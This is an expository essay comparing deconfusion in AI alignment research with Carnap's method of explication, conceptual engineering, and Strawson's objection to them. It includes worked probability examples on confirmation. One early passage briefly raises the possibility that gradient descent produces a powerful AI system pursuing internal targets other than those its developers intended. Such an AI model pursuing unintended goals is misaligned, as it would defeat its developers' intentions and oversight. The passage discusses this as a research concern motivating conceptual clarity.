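# Carnapian explication and conceptual engineering as precedents for deconfusion in AI alignment

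## What deconfusion is, and why philosophers' methods bear on it

AI alignment is the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also requires that the systems keep doing so as they become more capable. Much of the work is engineering, but some is conceptual. Researchers want to know whether a system is an agent, has goals or is optimizing for something, but they disagree on the criteria for each. They call turning such muddled ideas into usable ones deconfusion.

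Philosophers have done comparable work for much longer. In the 1940s Rudolf Carnap, a logician and philosopher of science, proposed a method he called explication, in which the philosopher replaces an inexact concept with a more exact and more useful one. Explication is now considered one form of conceptual engineering, which David Chalmers defines in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. Philosophers have argued for decades about when these methods work, but alignment researchers have so far made little use of that debate.

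### Soares's account

Nate Soares (2018) set out the idea of deconfusion in a research update for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The update carries his byline, though other MIRI staff wrote parts of it. Soares wanted to explain why a group worried about dangerous AI had spent years on abstract mathematics with no practical engineering use. He argued that researchers could not yet state the alignment problem precisely. Deconfusion, as he described it, lets a person "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

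Soares illustrated this with his own understanding of infinity. At ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 = 0. He added that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By twenty he was no longer puzzled, although he was no match for Georg Cantor, the nineteenth-century mathematician who worked out a coherent theory of infinite sizes. Cantor compared collections by pairing off their members. Adding eight items to an endless list doesn't change its size, because one can still pair the new list with the old one, item by item. Subtraction between infinite sizes has no definite answer in general, so the step that led to 8 = 0 is invalid. Soares had learned the better concepts from other people, and he concluded that a few researchers can do the hard part of deconfusion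 for everyone else.

Soares worried that AI developers can succeed without such clarity. Natural selection produced human brains, but people use them to pursue ends, such as eating ice cream, that only correlate with passing on their genes. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks, might likewise yield a powerful system whose internal targets differ from those its developers intended. To prevent that, researchers would have to know what it means to aim an optimizer at a task, and Soares admitted that he did not. He wrote that if pressed to explain "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to take care to avoid talking nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused.

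Alex Turner (TurnTrout), in *Danger of suggestive terminology*, remarks how often people worry about "goal-directed optimizers", are unsure what those are, and so decide to work on deconfusion. His suspicion is fair, because someone who fears a thing before they can say what it is may have got the fear from the word. Soares partly answered this objection with an example from the history of physics. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with electromagnetic findings that he could not formalize, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations, so a researcher can be mostly right before being clear. But Faraday could test his intuitions with experiments, and histories of science seldom discuss the intuitions that led nowhere.

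Soares's favourite example of successful deconfusion was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He was excited less by any theorem in it than by the fact that MIRI's researchers could not have written down any such theory a few years earlier. He conceded that outsiders would have to judge this kind of progress mostly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

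*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates deconfusion from two stronger claims that people have made for MIRI's research. One is that the research will produce a theory good enough to build at least one advanced AI system whose actions researchers can understand and predict in a satisfying way. The other is that the theory will let researchers do this for every AI system, whoever built it and however opaque it is. The argument from deconfusion requires neither result. The research could produce an imprecise theory, or no final theory at all, and still succeed if it left researchers much less confused. This makes the argument easier to defend, but it also removes the clearest test of whether the research has succeeded.

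### Shimi's later account

In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), the alignment researcher Adam Shimi tried to supply a test. Shimi describes deconfusion as reducing a confusing idea to better understood ones "with an application in mind". The researcher looks for the version of a concept that helps with a particular task, rather than for the concept's essence, and a version that serves one task may be useless for another. Shimi counts almost anything as an application, including curiosity, so the condition excludes very little by itself. It becomes useful once a researcher names the application beforehand, because other people can then check whether the new concept helped.

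Deconfusion produces what Shimi calls a "handle", a fixed form of an idea that people can use and criticise. His "holy grail" is a formal definition that leaves exactly the right amount of freedom, together with an argument that it captures the original idea and that no rival definition would do as well. Less ideal handles include looser formal definitions, definitions in terms of simpler concepts, lists of representative examples, and even stories. His examples range from Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking to *What failure looks like*, in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano narrates ways that alignment might fail. Sometimes the concepts needed for a definition are missing, and the researcher must first build a vocabulary or find a suitable one in another field.

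Shimi also lists ways of being confused. A person may say opposite things about a concept on different days. They may have too many intuitions about it to reconcile, or intuitions that cover only a few of the cases where it should apply. They may switch between two meanings of a word without noticing, and two people may disagree at length without finding where they differ. In the worst case, the available terms seem to draw the wrong distinctions. He excludes the confusion of a student who has not yet read the textbook, because studying is enough to resolve it.

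### Extension, vagueness, ambiguity and analysis

Several items on Shimi's list have older names in philosophy. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "island" includes Malta and Madagascar. A concept is vague when it has borderline cases that no further information would settle. For example, a pebble in the sea is not an island and a large enough rock is, but nobody can say how large a rock must be to count as one.

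Ambiguity is a different problem, in which one word has two or more meanings, each with its own extension. *Conceptual Engineering*, a post from about 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, uses the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. "Sound" can mean either a wave in the air or the experience of hearing it. People rarely need to separate the two in daily life, but in the empty forest there is a wave and nobody to hear it. Once people specify which meaning they intend, they can answer the question immediately.

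A second example in the post shows how an ambiguity can stay hidden. Suppose all the clay soil in a region is dark and all the sandy soil is light. Gardeners, who care about drainage, and artists, who care about colour, use the same two names for the soils and never disagree. Then someone digs up a light-coloured clay. The gardeners give it one name and the artists the other, and both groups are sure they are using the names as they always have.

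Many words become unclear when applied to AI systems, because features that occur together in people can occur separately in AI. In people, the ability to choose actions comes with intentions, feelings and responsibility, so there was little reason to specify which of these an agent must have. In reinforcement learning and robotics, an agent is a system that selects actions in response to inputs from its environment. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that AI companies use the word in this technical sense while encouraging the public to understand it in the everyday sense. "Alignment" is also ambiguous. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that researchers who seem to disagree about how to align AI often disagree about what they are trying to align, and that on one common conception an aligned system is just one that reliably carries out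 the tasks its users set. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "hallucination" as further examples of terms with competing or poorly specified definitions.

The traditional philosophical remedy is conceptual analysis, the attempt to state what an existing concept means. The philosopher proposes conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for the concept to apply, and critics look for counterexamples. Someone might define an island as land surrounded by water. Australia fits this definition, yet most people call it a continent, so the definition is too broad. The proposer adds "and smaller than a continent". A critic then points to a place that people call an island even though they can walk to it at low tide, so the definition is also too narrow. Each objection rests on an intuition, which is a judgement about whether the concept applies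 to a case, made without explicit inference.

Soares used this method in 2018 without naming it. He suggested that some alignment difficulties arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", which a chess program does not do. He first considered whether the phrase means that the possibilities the system considers literally include reality as it is. That condition is too strict, because ancient humans reasoned well about the world with no idea that physical equations describe it. He then considered whether the system must build small internal models of the whole of reality, and asked why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should count as one when a chessboard does not. He stopped there and said that the questions themselves were probably confused.

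Analyses often end like this, and many philosophers have concluded that the method requires too much of concepts. *Conceptual Engineering* describes the method's history as a collapse. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things a word refers to may share only overlapping resemblances, as members of a family do, and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch later developed a theory of concepts based on typical examples. If they are right about a concept, no list of conditions will match all of its uses, and there will always be more counterexamples. The post's history is partisan, however. One reader replied that Aristotle had already warned against demanding more precision than a subject allows.

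### Describing a concept and replacing it

A lawyer drafting a treaty on fishing rights can stipulate that, for this treaty, an island is land that stays above water at high tide and covers at least a stated area. The definition doesn't have to capture everything people mean by "island", so someone who objects that an excluded islet is an island has not refuted it. The objection may still matter if the definition would cause confusion or leave out islands the treaty is meant to cover, but it is then a drawback to weigh against the gain in precision.

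Carnap wanted philosophers to improve concepts for the sciences. In an essay in *The Philosopher*, Amie Thomasson contrasts asking how people do think with asking how they should. On her account, explication improves concepts such as "probability" or "species" so that scientists can use them in generalizations and laws. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, likewise treats explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, which allows for other kinds of re-engineering with legal or political purposes.

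Replacing a concept can go directly against intuition. In the 1990s Andy Clark and Chalmers argued that if a forgetful person relies on a notebook, the information in it can be one of that person's beliefs. Most speakers would not use the word "belief" that way. Conceptual analysis would treat this as a counterexample, but Clark thought the wider concept was more useful to cognitive science. *Conceptual Engineering* objects that Clark and Chalmers should have coined a new word, "e-belief", instead of redefining "belief", because people who use one word for two concepts soon misunderstand each other.

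Deconfusion in Shimi's sense means replacing a concept, since the application determines which version to keep. Soares never says whether he means replacing a concept or working out what people already mean by it, but his best example suggests replacement. Cantor gave later mathematicians a better concept of infinity, rather than discovering what mathematicians in 1700 had meant by the word.

### Who has made the comparison

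Soares takes his historical precedents from mathematics and physics. Besides Cantor, Faraday and Maxwell, he mentions Archimedes, who solved calculus problems long before anyone had formalized calculus, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who overhauled real analysis. He also lists the formal foundations of mathematics, to which philosophers such as Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell contributed much. He credits one philosopher's book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, with letting newcomers skip the muddled arguments about AI risk that serious people were having in 1998. But he presents the book as a product of deconfusion, and he cites no philosopher as a precedent for the method.

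Other writers have drawn the connection, mostly in forum posts. *Conceptual analysis for AI alignment*, on LessWrong, proposed that at least one person work full-time on what philosophers had already written about the concepts that matter for safety. The plan was to list those concepts, review the literature on each, and use anything helpful in technical papers. The post acknowledged that a concept might turn out to contain several coherent ones, or none. A reader replied with a link to a blog post that called conceptual analysis a complete failure. That objection is weaker against replacing concepts, which the proposal did not consider as a separate method.

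*Conceptual Engineering* introduced the replacement approach to the forum but did not discuss alignment. A commenter pointed out that the idea was older than the post suggested, since Carnap had urged philosophers in the 1940s and 1950s to explicate concepts rather than analyse them. A summary of a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin, *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses*, approached the subject from cognitive science.

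Shimi granted that conceptual engineering, which makes concepts for a purpose, is close to what he calls building handles, but he kept the word "deconfusion" for four reasons: conceptual engineering does not, in his view, include building new vocabularies or translating between fields; "engineering" is an odd name for writing stories; some alignment researchers already said "deconfusion"; and the philosophical term brings years of debate with it. The second and third reasons concern only the choice of word. His point about vocabularies looks weak because Chalmers's definition covers designing new concepts as well as repairing old ones, though translation between fields is harder to find there. The debate he wanted to avoid is the part of conceptual engineering most likely to be useful to alignment researchers, because it contains the objections that philosophers have already raised.

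Work from 2025 and 2026 remains scattered. *On Conceptual Engineering*, a blog post from December 2025, argues that agent foundations, the branch of alignment research that seeks a general theory of agents, needs conceptual engineering because there is no settled account of what an agent is. It doesn't mention Carnap. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses Carnap's criteria to judge competing definitions of intelligence. In the neighbouring field of computing education, Uppsala University's *Rethinking key concepts in the age of AI* (2026) describes a paper by Roger McDermott and colleagues that presents conceptual analysis alongside conceptual engineering for researchers. Philosophers have also started to treat some choices in machine learning, such as which variable a model should predict, as conceptual engineering. Direct, sustained comparisons of deconfusion and explication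 are harder to find. The closest may still be a short list in which Shimi gives reasons for not comparing them.

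## How Carnap's method of explication works

Carnap gave his fullest account of explication in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which appeared in Czech as *O explikaci* (Carnap, 1968). The book is about how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Scientists often said that an experiment confirmed a theory, or that current data supported quantum theory much better than the data of twenty years earlier had. They understood one another well enough for practical purposes, but they had no exact definition of "confirm", and Carnap wanted one. He first described explication in general, calling the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum.

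Carnap first described explication as transforming the old concept, then said he preferred to speak of replacing it. Brun agrees with the correction because the old and new rules of use differ, so there are two concepts even if people keep using one word for both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy still classes explication as "transformative" analysis.

### Clarifying the explicandum

Carnap insisted that the wording of the starting question matters, even though the explicandum will be inexact however one puts it. He complained that philosophers ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" and start answering without checking whether the word is clear enough to begin from.

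Before explicating a term, Carnap asked only that the speaker's use of it be clear enough for a listener to correctly predict how the speaker will interpret it in most simple, ordinary cases. The speaker gives examples of the uses they intend and the uses they want to exclude, perhaps with an informal explanation. Someone asking about salt can say that they mean the household substance, not the larger class of compounds that chemists call salts. Someone asking about truth can set aside "true friend" and "true democracy" and keep the sense in which a statement or a report is true. Explication comes after this clarification, when the first speaker offers "sodium chloride" and the second offers a definition such as the logician Alfred Tarski's, in the terms of an exact system.

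Clarification can sometimes settle a dispute by itself. Carnap held that "probability" had two main meanings, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. Science needs both, so he saw no reason for their supporters to fight each other. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, notes that he gave this step little explicit attention. He was more interested in building new concepts.

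### The four requirements

Carnap asked that the new concept (the explicatum) be similar to the old one (the explicandum), exact, fruitful and simple. Similarity means people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences. Exactness means explicit rules govern the concept's use and connect it to a system of scientific concepts. A fruitful concept supports many general statements, which are empirical laws if the concept is about the world and theorems if it belongs to logic. Simplicity applies to both the concept's definition and the laws that contain it.

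Carnap's main example comes from zoology. The everyday word "fish" once meant roughly "animal that lives in water", and it covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one and kept the word. To avoid confusion, Carnap called the old concept Fish and the new one Piscis. In his simplified definition, a Piscis is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and breathes through gills.

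On Carnap's account, people who called whales fish had made no mistake about whales, since they were applying their own concept, Fish, correctly. Zoologists changed a rule of language when they replaced Fish with Piscis, which excludes whales and seals, although factual discoveries gave them the reason to do it. They could have chosen an equally exact concept that included whales and seals and was much closer to Fish. They didn't because animals that live in water have too little else in common, whereas a zoologist can make many general statements about the animals Piscis covers. A zoologist can use Piscis to express most of what people used to express with Fish, but often has to rephrase. Brun remarks that fishmongers can keep using the old concept.

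Carnap approved of zoologists giving up a good deal of similarity for fruitfulness. He ranked simplicity last. Scientists use many complicated concepts because they work, and simplicity matters only when candidates are about equally good on the other criteria.

Exactness is harder to rank. In a later reply to critics, Carnap wrote that the only essential requirement is that the explicatum be more precise than the explicandum. Brun objects that Piscis would improve on Fish even if it had just as many borderline cases, because its advantage is its different extension. He therefore asks only that the explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum. He also requires that the explicatum have a single meaning and that its rules never imply that it both applies and fails to apply to the same thing. No gain elsewhere can make up for failing either of these two conditions.

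Similarity causes a different difficulty, because even requiring the old and new concepts to overlap in extension is sometimes too strict. Set theorists have defined the number two as {{∅}} and as {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set. Both definitions support ordinary arithmetic, but they pick out different sets, so at least one of them is not what people had been calling "two". Brun concludes that similarity has to mean that the new concept can serve the old one's purposes in the contexts that matter. For example, botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries but exclude strawberries. Their concept would be a poor replacement for the old one in cooking, but botanists don't need it for that.

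A definition can be exact without mathematical notation, as when a zoologist defines Piscis in plain English, and notation alone is not enough. The mathematician Giuseppe Peano wrote down five axioms for arithmetic using the undefined terms "zero", "number" and "successor", and from them one can derive formulas such as 3 + 2 = 5. But infinitely many collections of objects satisfy the axioms, and someone who knew nothing else would have no idea how to check the sentence "I have 5 fingers on my right hand". Frege and Russell solved this problem by defining the numbers in logical terms that already had a meaning. Carnap thought that some writers on probability had also given only axioms, and had mistaken them for an explication.

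### From "warm" to temperature

Much of Carnap's chapter discusses the forms an explicatum can take. "Warm" is a classificatory concept, which sorts things into a few groups. "Warmer" is comparative and relates two things. Temperature is quantitative, because it assigns numbers. Carnap thought that scientific language often develops in this order. People said "warmer," for example, before anyone had built a thermometer. He also thought that each step allows more precise descriptions and more comprehensive laws.

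When physicists replace how warm things feel with the concept of temperature, similarity requires that x have the higher temperature in most cases where x feels warmer than y. Exceptions are allowed. Suppose a person enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, though the thermometer gives the same reading or a slightly lower one. Nobody treats this as a counterexample to the concept of temperature. The person says "I thought the room was warmer, but I was wrong", and so already accepts temperature as the standard for "warmer".

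Carnap did not require the converse, even in most cases, since two objects can differ in temperature when nobody can feel the difference. Defining temperature so that objects have the same temperature whenever they feel the same would be closer to the explicandum, but Carnap rejected this definition because it would complicate both the method of measurement and the resulting laws. Under it, one bowl of water could also have the same temperature as a second, and the second the same as a third, even though the third felt warmer than the first.

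Carnap also considered what scientists would have done without a useful quantitative concept of temperature. A column of mercury expands more in contact with a warmer body, and measuring the expansion gives a number. If scientists could see the mercury rise or fall but couldn't measure by how much, they could still define "warmer" exactly, and that would be their explicatum. If they could measure the expansion but found no important laws containing the numbers, they would drop temperature as unfruitful and keep the comparative concept "warmer". Psychologists, he wrote, had sometimes defined a quantity by a precise test and later abandoned it because they found no laws connecting it to anything else. He advised anyone who cannot find a good quantitative concept to try a comparative one before giving up, which he thought social scientists often failed to consider.

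### Better or worse, but not correct

Carnap argued that it makes no good sense to ask whether a proposed explicatum is correct, because the problem it addresses is inexact. A question about the product of 3 and 5 is exact, so its answer is right or wrong, but the question in an explication contains the explicandum, which is inexact. One can ask only whether and to what degree an explicatum is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another. The case of Piscis suggests a further reason. Whales were not a borderline case of Fish, so inexactness alone cannot explain why zoologists were free to exclude them. They were free to do so because they wanted the concept for zoology, and a different purpose might have called for a different concept.

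One concept can therefore have several explicata at once, and a later, more exact one may replace any of them. But a proposal can still fail outright. Brun's example is a definition of hardness under which diamonds are soft.

Willard Van Orman Quine, who had attacked Carnap's project in 1951, adopted the word "explication" in 1960 and summed it up as "explication is elimination". His model example was the ordered pair. Mathematicians need to speak of a pair (a, b) in which the order matters, but it is unclear what sort of object such a pair might be. Their one requirement is that (a, b) and (c, d) be identical only if a is c and b is d. The set {{a}, {a, b}} meets this requirement, so mathematicians can use it wherever pairs had been useful and stop supposing that pairs exist in addition to sets, which removes the question of what a pair really is.

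Scholars disagree about how far Quine's method differs from Carnap's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Quine closer to Russell, whose analyses aimed to show that some supposed entities are dispensable, and says that on such a view an explication can be correct or incorrect. Brun thinks that Quine and Carnap understood the method in much the same way but used it differently. The ordered pair supports Brun, because other sets meet the same condition equally well and Quine had no reason to call one of them correct. Their aims did differ, since Quine wanted to do without the old objects and Carnap wanted a concept more useful to scientists. Peter Strawson thought that Carnap had merely changed the subject.

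### Brun's recipe

Carnap said more about what makes a good explicatum than about how to find one. Brun expands his remarks into a four-step recipe: identifying the task, stating the conditions that an adequate explicatum must meet, introducing the explicatum, and assessing it. Carnap covers part of each step, and most of what he leaves out comes at the beginning. Brun asks for the theory in which the new concept will be used, the functions of the old concept that are worth keeping, and the problems that the new one should solve. He then turns Carnap's general requirements into conditions for the particular case. These include clear examples and non-examples, as well as conditions concerning logical structure, relations to neighbouring concepts, and needs of the theory such as ease of measurement.

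Brun illustrates the recipe with Friedrich Mohs's scale of mineral hardness. The explicandum is "x is harder than y", and the relevant sense is resistance to scratching, since a mineral that resists scratching may still break easily. The purpose is to help mineralogists identify minerals. Diamond must count as harder than most other minerals, and talc as not hard at all. If x is harder than y and y is harder than z, then x must be harder than z, and no two minerals may each be harder than the other. The concept should apply to all minerals, which matters more than numerical precision. Brun then introduces the explicatum: x is harder than y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark.

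It meets most of the conditions well, but some minerals resist scratching more on one face, or in one direction, than in another, so the result of a test can depend on how someone holds the specimens. Brun considers this a minor flaw compared with the test's wide scope and ease of use. A physicist studying how crystals deform might weigh it differently. This last step has no mechanical procedure, because most of the conditions are matters of degree and nobody has exact rules for trading one against another.

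### Revising concepts together

The recipe still treats concepts one at a time, and Brun (2017), in *Conceptual re-engineering*, argues that Carnap's account shares this limitation. Defining an explicatum requires other concepts, which may themselves need explicating. Virtues such as consistency and explanatory power belong mainly to whole theories, and often the theory doesn't exist yet. Logicians, for example, developed their logic and its definition of "valid argument" together.

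Brun's other complaint is that Carnap describes a straight path from explicandum to explicatum, although later steps can expose faults in earlier ones. Carnap met such a case in 1953, when he and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel tried to explicate the amount of information in a statement. Under one condition they considered, the information in "A and B" is the sum of the information in A and in B exactly when the two have no factual consequence in common. Under another, the amounts add up whenever A and B are basic, independent statements, such as "this ball is red" and "that ball is heavy". No single concept can satisfy both conditions, because "A or B" follows from A and from B, so even independent statements share a factual consequence. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that they needed two explicata.

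Brun turns to Nelson Goodman, a philosopher who worked on similar problems at about the same time as Carnap, for an alternative to the straight path. Goodman held that usage guides a definition, which then guides further usage, and that people may correct each in light of the other. He also considered concepts in groups. If a geometer defines points as certain pairs of intersecting lines, then "to the left of" has to become a relation between such pairs, and "to the right of" has to be its reverse. Any definition of a point is acceptable if the whole system keeps the relations that geometers rely on.

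Brun concludes from this that Carnap's similarity requirement should be split into two tasks. The first adjusts the extension of the old concept, for instance by removing whales from Fish, and the old and new extensions should overlap. The second replaces the adjusted concept with one from the target theory, which only needs to preserve structure. This explains why two different sets can both serve as the number two, even though nobody would accept a definition of fish that covered only birds.

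Brun is surely right about how people develop theories. But mutual adjustment allows anyone whose definition fails a condition to revise the condition instead. In the information case, the two conditions contradicted each other, which was an independent reason to revise. Without such a reason, stating conditions beforehand would do very little to stop people from keeping a definition because they like it.

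### A worked example: confirmation

Carnap's treatment of "confirms" shows the method at its best. In 1945 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel noticed that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation lead to an absurd result. Let E be any evidence and H any hypothesis.

1. E confirms E, because evidence confirms whatever follows from it.
2. E confirms "E and H". Evidence for a statement seems to support a stronger theory that entails it, in the way that evidence for Kepler's laws of planetary motion was said to support Newton's physics, and "E and H" entails E.
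3. E confirms H. Evidence for a theory seems to support whatever follows from the theory, and H follows from "E and H".

Since H could be anything, the colour of a playing card would confirm every theory of how the moon formed. Hempel avoided this in his own definition of confirmation by rejecting at least one of the assumptions. Carnap explained that they had all looked plausible because people had been using "confirms" in two senses.

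P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability given E. In the absolute sense, E confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than some threshold, say 1/2. In the incremental sense, E confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). If someone draws a card from a shuffled deck of 52 and learns that it is black, the probability that it is the ace of spades doubles from 1/52 to 1/26. The evidence confirms this hypothesis incrementally but not absolutely, because 1/26 is below 1/2.

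The same deck shows where Hempel's derivation fails. Let E be "the card is black" and let H be "the card is a heart or the ace of spades". Then "E and H" amounts to "the card is the ace of spades".

| Step | H is probable given E | E raises the probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| E confirms E | Holds: the probability is 1 | Holds: from 1/2 to 1 |
| E confirms "E and H" | Fails: the probability is only 1/26 | Holds: from 1/52 to 1/26 |
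| So E confirms H | Valid step: H is at least as probable as "E and H" | Fails: from 14/52 to 1/26 |

The assumption in step 1 is true in both senses, provided that E was neither certain nor impossible beforehand. Step 2 is valid only in the incremental sense. The probability of "E and H" given E is P(E and H) divided by P(E), which is greater than P(E and H) as long as E was uncertain and the conjunction was possible. Step 3 is valid in the absolute sense, because a statement is never more probable than what follows from it, but it can fail in the incremental sense. For example, learning that the card is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades, but lowers the probability that it is a heart or the ace of spades from about 27 per cent to about 4. Neither sense makes all three steps valid, so the absurd conclusion doesn't follow in either.

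The general principle behind step 2 is too strong even in the incremental sense. Learning that the card is black raises the probability of "a spade or the ace of hearts" from 14/52 to 1/2. The ace of hearts entails that statement, but a black card cannot be the ace of hearts. The principle holds in the narrower case that Hempel's derivation uses, where the stronger statement also entails the evidence.

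In the preface to the second edition of his book, in 1962, Carnap admitted that parts of the first edition had confused the two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the resulting explication as a success by his own requirements, because both definitions are more exact than the informal idea and need nothing more complicated than conditional probability. They also connect scientific confirmation to statistics and, with some further assumptions about P, yield many traditional patterns of inductive reasoning. Hilary Putnam and Clark Glymour, among others, later criticised the approach.

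The definitions also leave choices open. One way to measure how much E supports H is the difference between P(H | E) and P(H). By this measure, learning that the card is black supports "the card is a spade", which rises from 1/4 to 1/2, more than it supports "the card is the ace of spades", which gains only 1/52. If we use the ratio instead, the support is equal, because both probabilities double. The definitions don't determine P itself either. Everyone agrees on the probabilities for a shuffled deck, but few scientific hypotheses have agreed probabilities. In 1950 Carnap still hoped to single out one measure, which he called c*, on logical grounds alone.

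## The objection that a precise concept changes the subject

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who studied how concepts work in everyday language, made the best-known objection to explication in a 1963 essay. It appeared in the Library of Living Philosophers' *Rudolf Carnap*, which also contains Carnap's replies to his critics. Strawson accepted that scientists may replace a vague concept with an exact one for their own purposes, but he denied that this solves a typical philosophical problem. He argued that such problems come from the ordinary concept, so a philosopher who answers with a substitute has only changed the subject. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

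### Strawson's argument

Later writers often quote Strawson's remark about the heart without the argument behind it, which Pinder (2018) reconstructs in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. Strawson was thinking mainly of puzzles in which someone reasons from familiar concepts, by steps that all seem sound, to a conclusion that seems absurd. For example, someone might reason that a vivid dream can be indistinguishable from waking life, so nobody knows that they are not dreaming, and therefore nobody knows that they are sitting in a chair. Strawson held that a solution must show either what is wrong with the reasoning or why the conclusion is acceptable, and must also explain why things had seemed otherwise.

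Pinder fills in the details of Strawson's example, which was about warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. If we replace "warm" with temperature, the puzzle disappears. The plate has the temperature that the thermometer shows, and anyone who judges it differently by touch is mistaken. But it doesn't follow that Jessica or Luke was mistaken about whether the plate was warm, and we still don't know why neither seemed mistaken. Pinder suggests that people use "warm" both to describe objects and to report how they feel, whereas physicists use temperature only to describe objects. If the puzzle comes from mixing these two uses, a concept with only one of them will avoid the puzzle without explaining it.

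Carnap had a partial answer to this objection, since people already trust a thermometer over their senses when judging how warm a room is. They are less willing to do so with a bath, and nobody would use a thermometer reading to tell a shivering bather that the water is warm.

Strawson also considered philosophers who try to keep the new concept as close as possible to the old one. In Pinder's illustration, a plate is warm if it would feel warm to a typical healthy person at room temperature. On this definition either Jessica or Luke is wrong, but neither seemed wrong because both have a fair claim to be typical. Strawson thought this kind of definition contributed little to solving the puzzle, not that it changed the subject. The philosopher has to explain how the new concept resembles the old one, and that explanation might have solved the puzzle by itself.

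### Carnap's replies

Carnap answered that people often deceive themselves when they think they know how to use an ordinary word. A word can work well in daily life and still lead to contradictions in an unusual context. He thought Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that nothing can move, came from misinterpreting the words for motion. If imprecision produced the puzzle, a more precise language can remove it and nothing is lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his reply as saying that the original problem was a fake one.

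Carnap also denied that there is a sharp line between ordinary and constructed language. Precision developed gradually, and everyday speech has absorbed exact expressions such as "at 4:30 p.m." People could have grown up speaking a very different language, so he saw no reason to give the present one special authority. He compared natural language to a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some of them. Nobody, he argued, would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

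*Explication Defended* (Maher 2007) argues that the analogy fails because Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the pocketknife, whereas the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* (Schroeder and Preston 2019) adds that Strawson never needed a sharp line between kinds of language, since a difference of degree is enough for his argument. The paper also distinguishes being able to use a word from being able to explain its meaning, since someone who cannot answer Zeno can still tell a moving cart from a stationary one.

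Schroeder and Preston defend ordinary concepts even where these give no answer. If a machine turned one person into two exact copies, we would not know whether both were the original person. They see no defect in this, because a concept only has to suit people's needs in their current environment. This defence is reasonable for science fiction but weaker for AI, because developers can copy a program whenever they like, and a concept that never had to cover copies may now need revising.

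### Maher's defence and Pinder's assessment

Maher gave a reply he considered better than Carnap's. Suppose a philosopher wants to know whether some ordinary sentence is true, so she constructs precise counterparts of its concepts, writes the corresponding precise sentence, and proves or disproves it. Maher agrees with Strawson that this doesn't yet answer the question, but he thinks it can help in three ways. Writing the precise sentence often shows that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. If the precise concepts have matched the ordinary ones in other cases, that is some reason to expect them to match here. And the philosopher can translate the proof back into ordinary terms and see whether it still seems sound.

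His example is the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that seeing something that is both F and G raises the probability that all Fs are G. On this view, seeing a white swan always supports "all swans are white". But in terms of probability, whether it does depends on what else is known. Suppose a visitor to an island knows that it has 1,000 birds, and that either 10 are swans, all white, or 500 are swans, 499 of them white. The visitor considers these equally likely, then meets a bird at random and sees that it is a white swan. The chance of this was 10 in 1,000 in the first case and 499 in 1,000 in the second. The probability that all the island's swans are white therefore falls from 1/2 to 10/509, or about 2 per cent.

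Nicod had not said what background evidence he was assuming. Maher considered the case with no background evidence, which philosophers had disagreed about. He defined a precise counterpart of "confirms", proved that Nicod's claim is false under that definition, and argued that the proof also makes sense in ordinary language.

Schroeder and Preston reply with a dilemma. If the precise concept differs considerably from the ordinary one, the proof may depend on the difference, and then it doesn't help with the original question. If the two hardly differ, the philosopher could have argued in ordinary terms from the start. Schroeder and Preston also doubt that a good match in other cases shows much, because people turn to a precise concept exactly where it's unclear whether the ordinary one applies, and there the precise concept has nothing to match.

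The doubt about matching is serious, but the dilemma is less convincing. Anyone can follow the swan argument, which concerns probability in the ordinary sense, but few people would have thought of it without putting numbers to the two cases. A method that helps people find good arguments is useful even if they can later state those arguments without it.

Pinder thinks that Maher's arguments are compatible with Strawson's main charge, that explication changes the subject. In a full explication, the theorist replaces the old concept within the theory, though not necessarily in everyday conversation. In a partial explication, the theorist uses the new concept alongside the old one. Maher's arguments need both concepts, because they end with a conclusion about the old one. Strawson's charge applies only to full explication. But Pinder also thinks Strawson underrated what a precise concept can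 contribute, since Maher's kind of argument requires one.

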